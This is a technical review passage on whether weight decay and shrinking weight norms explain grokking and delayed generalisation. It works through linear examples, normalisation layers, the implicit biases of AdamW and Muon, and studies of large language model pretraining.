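When there are more noise features than training examples (d > k), the noise features alone can fit all k labels. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that the slow phase then leads to θ = 0, where the model has only memorised the training labels and its accuracy on new inputs is 50%.

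The norms explain why. Using the true feature alone requires uv = 1/ε, which costs u² + v² = 2/ε. Memorising with the noise features costs about k/(d − k). A fit that uses both costs

2θ/ε + (1 − θ)²·k/(d − k),

which is smallest at θ = 1 − (d − k)/(εk) if this is positive, and at θ = 0 otherwise. So the conclusion of Gning and Dohmatob holds for ε below (d − k)/k. Their equation for the slow phase leaves out a term that is small only when ε is, but their exact formula for the end point gives the same threshold as λ tends to zero. With 400 examples and 440 noise features, the minimum-norm solution depends on ε as follows:

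| Size ε of the true feature | Contribution θ | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.8% |

The true feature determines the label exactly in every row. Multiplying one input by 20 raises the minimum-norm solution's accuracy from chance to near-perfect, because it lets the true rule fit the labels with a smaller norm. For small ε, weight decay also removes any reliance on the true feature that the model had at the start, since θ shrinks as exp(−2λt). The first three claims about the norm can all hold here even though the fourth fails completely. Gning and Dohmatob derived this case but did not test it experimentally, and their experiments all have fewer noise features than examples.

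**Fewer noise features than examples.** When d is below k, the noise features can't fit all the labels, so the true feature has to do the rest. In one setting, with k = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, the noise features can bring training accuracy to about 99.9% early on. The training loss is then still about a tenth of its initial value, and this remaining error slowly strengthens the true feature. Without any weight decay, θ grows toward 1 on a time scale of

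1/(2ε(1 − d/k)),

which is 500 time units here. Test accuracy rises to 100% long after the model has classified nearly all the training examples correctly.

The norm increases during this change. If θ starts at 0.1, the squared norm rises from about 27 after the early fit to 200 at the end, because the product uv has to reach 100 even though the noise weights vanish.

With weight decay λ, θ approaches 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/k)) instead of 1. Reaching 95% test accuracy in this setting requires θ above 0.83, so λ has to stay below about 0.00017. In a run with λ = 0.001, the model never reached 95%. With 395 noise features and a very weak signal, even λ = 0.00001 was too large. Weight decay below the threshold also delays generalisation, whereas it sped up generalisation in the λ sweeps on modular addition.

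This result means that a delayed jump in test accuracy doesn't by itself show that a falling norm caused the improvement. The result doesn't contradict the theorems about the slow phase, because they describe movement after the training loss has reached a minimum, and here the loss is still above zero when training accuracy is already high.

### Generalising while the norm rises

Other researchers have found the same separation in neural networks. Truong and colleagues argue from their clamping experiments that the norm controls the timing of grokking, but they also list several results that challenge this view.

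Golechha trained networks on MNIST and on IMDb film reviews, and the networks grokked outside the range of norms that Liu and colleagues predict. Some grokked without weight decay, while their norm rose. Golechha concluded that the norm is only correlated with generalisation. If the loss is cross-entropy, we would expect the raw norm to rise, and the norm needed for a margin of 1 can still fall. Golechha's result therefore rules out a fixed range of raw norms as a condition for generalising, but not a bias toward large margins.

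Minegishi and colleagues extracted a sparse subnetwork, which they call a "grokking ticket", and trained it alongside a dense network with the same norm. The subnetwork generalised faster, so the norm alone can't determine the delay before generalisation. However, the two networks may have started at different distances from their minimum-norm solutions. In a linear model, the squared norm of a perfect fit is the squared norm of the minimum-norm solution plus the squared distance from it. Removing weights changes the set of perfect fits and can raise the minimum norm, so a subnetwork can be closer to its minimum-norm solution than a dense network with the same norm. Testing this explanation would require measuring the smallest norm at which each network fits the training data, which is hard to do.

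Notsawo and colleagues replaced the Euclidean penalty with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions. The networks still grokked, often while their Euclidean norm grew. According to Xu and colleagues, the analysis by Notsawo and colleagues has an early phase that minimises the loss and a later phase, driven by the penalty, with a time scale proportional to 1/(ηλ). The two phases therefore also occur with a different measure of size.

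In the earlier example with x = (1, 2), y = 2, moving from the smallest Euclidean fit, (0.4, 0.8), to the smallest ℓ1 fit, (0, 1), raises the squared Euclidean norm from 0.8 to 1, but it removes all of the test error if (0, 1) are the true weights. Notsawo and colleagues also found that adding depth can cause grokking without any explicit penalty. This is harder to attribute to weight decay, though depth can itself favor low-rank solutions when the initial weights are small.

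Truong and colleagues respond by limiting their claim. They think the norm controls the delay when it sets the size of the network's outputs, and has less control when a penalty favours some other property or when the solution to a task isn't tied to a particular norm.

Prieto and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Xu and colleagues, offer a numerical explanation for why many networks don't grok without weight decay. If it is right, this failure isn't necessarily evidence that the networks need a small norm. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, rounding can therefore make its probability exactly 1 and the computed loss exactly zero. The part of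 the gradient that raises the correct logit then vanishes, and training can stall before the network generalises.

Weight decay keeps the outputs small enough to avoid this, so it could help a network grok without leading it to a smaller-norm solution. Under cross-entropy, an experiment that only compares training with and without weight decay can't separate the two effects. Musat's modular addition runs and the regression experiments of Boursier and colleagues use squared loss, which doesn't involve softmax, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. Gromov showed in 2023 that two-layer networks can grok modular arithmetic without any regularisation.

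## Normalisation layers, adaptive optimisers and large models

The theorems about the slow phase assume plain gradient descent, and most of the experiments used small networks. Large models contain normalisation layers and are trained with optimisers such as AdamW or Muon, usually on so much data that training makes only about one pass through it. Each of these differences changes the effect of weight decay.

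### Weights whose size has no effect

A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard size. LayerNorm, the usual kind in transformers, subtracts the mean of each activation vector and divides by its standard deviation. If a weight matrix feeds directly into such a layer, multiplying the matrix by a positive number doesn't change the layer's output. The simple model f(w, x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)/‖w‖ has the same property. It computes the same function at w = (1, 2) as at w = (0.1, 0.2), although the squared norm falls from 5 to 0.05.

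If the property holds for all the weights, any positive multiple of a perfect fit is also a perfect fit, so w is a tangent direction and P(w)w = w. Steepest descent on the norm then moves the weights straight toward the origin without changing the function the network computes. There is no minimum-norm solution, because any perfect fit can be scaled down further and the function is undefined at zero. The first two claims can therefore hold without any effect on predictions.

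The size of the weights still matters for training. The loss doesn't change along w, so its gradient is perpendicular to w, and halving the weights doubles the gradient. A gradient step therefore turns the weight vector as if the weights had length 1 and the learning rate were

η/‖w‖²,

which is called the effective learning rate. Weight decay raises it by shrinking ‖w‖. With AdamW, whose steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is closer to η/‖w‖.

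The shrinking eventually stops. Because the gradient is perpendicular to w, each step adds η² times the squared gradient length to ‖w‖², while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². If gradient noise has typical length σ/‖w‖, the two balance at

‖w‖⁴ = ησ²/(2λ),

where the effective learning rate is √(2ηλ)/σ. At equilibrium, then, λ no longer sets the strength of a preference for small weights. It sets, together with η, how fast the direction of the weights changes.

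Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, proved that the direction then reaches the same random equilibrium from every start near the set of minimisers, in about 1/(ηλ) steps up to a logarithmic factor. They assume that the minimisers form a connected manifold and that gradient noise persists on it in every tangent direction. The noise moves the weights along the manifold. When η and λ shrink in a fixed ratio, SGD without weight decay follows the same distribution of directions, but its norm keeps growing, so it slows down. To get as far as SGD with decay gets in n steps, it needs

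(exp(4ηλn) − 1)/(4ηλ)

steps. At ηλ = 0.0004, 2,500 steps with decay correspond to about 33,000 without it, and 7,500 correspond to about 100 million.

At those settings (η = 0.8, λ = 0.0005), they trained a normalised image classifier on CIFAR-10. The norm settled within 100 epochs, but training for longer before lowering the learning rate kept improving the test accuracy reached afterwards. In this theory, the delay is also proportional to 1/(ηλ), up to the logarithm, even though the norm is constant during the late improvement. So finding that scaling in a normalised network doesn't show that a falling norm caused the improvement.

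Networks with equal norms can also have different test errors. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained 18-layer ResNets on images with the same λ but different learning rates for the first 250 epochs, then lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. The runs ended with the same norm and training loss, but those that started with a large learning rate had a lower test error. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay sustains the gradient noise by keeping the cross-entropy loss from vanishing, and that this noise moves the network toward weights to which its outputs are less sensitive. This would be the same kind of drift that label noise causes.

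### The norm clamp with and without LayerNorm

Transformers are only partly insensitive to the size of their weights. Several layers add their outputs to a shared vector before a LayerNorm rescales it, so enlarging one layer's weights increases its share of the sum. The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the normalised vector into logits, so scaling up this matrix scales up the logits.

In their clamping study, Truong and colleagues compared a one-layer attention model with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation varied by 15–17% across training set sizes, while the norm of the unembedding varied by only 3–5%. Clamping the unembedding above its usual norm increased the time to generalisation by at most a factor of about two, and clamping an earlier group of weights had a similar effect. Without LayerNorm, clamping the total norm 15% above its usual value raised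 the median time to generalisation from 6,608 steps to 73,966.

The earlier weights had a similar effect, which is a reason not to treat the unembedding's norm as the hidden cause. A larger norm also lowers the effective learning rate of weights that feed into a normalisation layer, which could produce a modest delay. Lyle and colleagues, whose work Truong and colleagues discuss, argue that the effective learning rate drives grokking in general. But the effective learning rate can't be the whole explanation in the clamped network without normalisation, where the norm changed the delay far more than the learning rate did.

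### What AdamW and Muon minimise

At each step, AdamW subtracts ηmⱼ/√vⱼ and ηλwⱼ from weight wⱼ. Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay coefficient, and mⱼ and vⱼ are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient. While the gradient keeps the same sign, mⱼ/√vⱼ is close to 1 or −1, however small the gradient is. A weight can settle only where the two terms cancel on average. Since the average of mⱼ/√vⱼ can't stay above 1 in size, no weight can settle at a value larger than 1/λ in size.

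Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, turned this into a theorem about training on the full dataset at every step. If the learning rate never rises, its sum is infinite, and the average for mⱼ is no longer than the one for vⱼ, then any point to which AdamW converges satisfies the KKT conditions for the problem

minimise L(w) subject to |wⱼ| ≤ 1/λ for every j.

The constraint limits the ℓ∞ norm, and the squared Euclidean norm appears nowhere in the problem.

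On its own, this theorem does little to narrow down which perfect fit AdamW reaches. The loss gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so every perfect fit inside the box satisfies the conditions. At λ = 0.1 the box allows weights up to 10 in magnitude, and as λ tends to zero it expands to include all possible weights. But the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and AdamW doesn't stop at every point that meets them.

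In the linear model with the single example x = (1, 2), y = 2, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. AdamW divides each gradient by its own typical size, so both weights receive the same gradient update (ignoring the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator). Weight decay multiplies the difference w₂ − w₁ by 1 − ηλ at every step. If the training loss stays near zero, the weights end near (0.67, 0.67), the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm. Plain gradient descent with weight decay ends at (0.4, 0.8). If AdamW starts from (0.4, 0.8), the squared Euclidean norm rises from 0.80 to 0.89 during the slow phase.

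This agrees with the earlier formula for an optimiser with fixed per-weight learning rates, here in the ratio 2 to 1. With several training examples, the gradients for different weights no longer keep a constant ratio, and the end point is harder to find. The time scale is still 1/(ηλ), which may be why experiments with AdamW match the predicted timing even though the path is different. Gradient noise adds a drift that reduces the form of sharpness Li and colleagues identified for Adam.

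Muon's orthogonalisation sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's momentum to 1. Xie and Li's theorem for the simpler case without momentum covers any norm, and for updates like Muon's the matching norm is the largest singular value. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proved that constant weight decay confines the singular values to at most 1/λ in a simple quadratic problem, even if the best solution lies outside that limit. (In practice Muon's step also includes a factor that grows with the matrix, which raises the limit.)

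In the example, the two weights form a matrix with a single row, so the momentum has only one singular value. Muon's update then points along (1, 2), and the weights end near (0.4, 0.8). So AdamW and Muon can settle at different perfect fits with the same data and λ.

### How long the slow phase would take

At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is about 33,000 steps. Decoupled weight decay then takes about 150,000 steps to shrink a component of the weights to 1% of its original size if no gradient acts on it.

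Learning rates usually fall during training, which slows the decay further. What matters is the sum of ηλ over all steps. A common schedule follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak learning rate, which makes the average 55% of the peak. We can compare runs by the share of an untouched part of the weights that would survive:

| Run | Peak η | λ | Steps | 1/(ηλ) at peak | Sum of ηλ | Share left |
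|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, addition modulo 97, until it generalised | 0.001 | 1 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 12% |
| GPT-2 with 124 million weights (D'Angelo and colleagues) | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 16,700 | 1.65 | 19% |
| Language model with 932 million weights (Apte) | 0.0048 | 0.1 | 376,000 | 2,080 | 99 | almost none |

The slow phase would be incomplete in the GPT-2 run, but no trace of the starting weights would remain in Apte's run, which uses Muon with a much higher learning rate. Therefore, not all large models train too briefly for weight decay to act.

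Some recipes fix the total decay. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) scales λ as 1/(ηT) for a run of T steps, so the sum of ηλ is about the same for any run length. Under such a rule, longer training doesn't make the slow phase more complete.

Apte instead multiplies the decay by η/η_max, the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak. If the sum of η² over an endless run is finite, the total decay is also finite and never fully removes the starting weights. In the actual run, the total would still be about 73, more than enough to effectively erase them.

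### Language models trained in one pass

The more basic difficulty is that these models have no zero-loss set to move along. D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 run processed about 3.3 billion tokens, or 26 for every weight. With so many more tokens than weights, we would not expect any setting of the weights to predict every token perfectly, and the next word in ordinary text often can't be predicted with certainty anyway. Apte's largest model ended with a validation loss of about 2.6, far from zero.

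There is also little overfitting for a smaller norm to reduce. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without weight decay, but weight decay still lowered the final training loss. They reproduced the whole loss curve without decay by adjusting the learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched the runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. In this setting weight decay acted as a learning-rate schedule, at least in 32-bit arithmetic. In a common 16-bit format, the matched runs diverged, so decay also helped keep training stable.

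Apte's comparison is even harder to reconcile with the fourth claim. In the largest model, the root-mean-square weight at the end of training was 0.029 with constant decay and 0.16 with scaled decay. But the run with smaller weights had the higher validation loss, 2.675 against 2.630, and constant decay also did worse in the three smaller models. The updates were about the same size in both runs, so relative to the weights they were 5.4 times as large under constant decay. An effective learning rate that stays too high late in training could explain the difference in loss.

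Other work also treats weight decay as a way to control training. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) raises λ in proportion to the square root of a model's width, so that each layer amplifies its input by the same amount at every width. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), λ values below 0.1 hardly changed the validation loss after pretraining, values from 0.1 to 3 helped or hurt depending on the setting, and a value of 10 could do substantial damage.

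**Repeated data.** Weight decay matters more when a model sees the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual decay of 0.1, too many passes or too many weights eventually raised the validation loss. They then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the decay together:

| Weights | Passes through the data | Learning rate | Best λ |
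|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

With this tuning, larger models always did better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports that strong decay greatly helps diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage instead of writing it word by word.

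These models are the closest large-scale match to the overparameterised networks in the theory, since the largest has seven weights per token. But the best weight decay is strong, with 1/(ηλ) between about 200 and 420 steps, so the results don't cover the limit of small λ. They are closer to the linear results on noisy labels, where a moderate penalty beats an exact fit. The experiments also don't separate the effect of a smaller norm from that of a higher effective learning rate or more persistent noise.

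### Delayed generalisation in large models

To apply the norm account to large models, we would need evidence that generalisation lags behind fitting and that weight decay determines the length of the lag. Researchers have reported the lag but have not yet shown that weight decay determines its length.

Li, Fan and Zhou (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights trained in roughly one pass over its data. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on mathematics, code and question answering. The model memorised different groups of training texts at different times, and its performance on related test questions improved later, with longer lags for the groups it memorised last.

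Part of this pattern follows from the method, because they grouped the test questions by the step after which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy had to jump at that step. Only the order of the two events is informative, and it depends on how they paired training texts with test questions. They also acknowledge that the model can reach a low loss on a text before it has seen it. This is not memorisation in the sense used for modular addition.

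Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining caused the improvement. They tested grammar without fine-tuning, by checking whether their models, which had 35 to 130 million weights, gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They split the pairs according to whether the decisive phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases before they reached it on the others. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such a long lag. However, familiar phrases probably also contain more common words, so these pairs may be easier.

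The timing doesn't suggest a slow phase driven by weight decay. The lags occurred within the first 2,000 steps, at peak learning rates of 0.001 or less. With the usual decay of 0.1, the timescale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ), would be at least 10,000 steps. Muckatira and colleagues compared model sizes and random seeds, and the OLMoE checkpoints came from a single training run, so neither study tested whether stronger decay shortens the lag.
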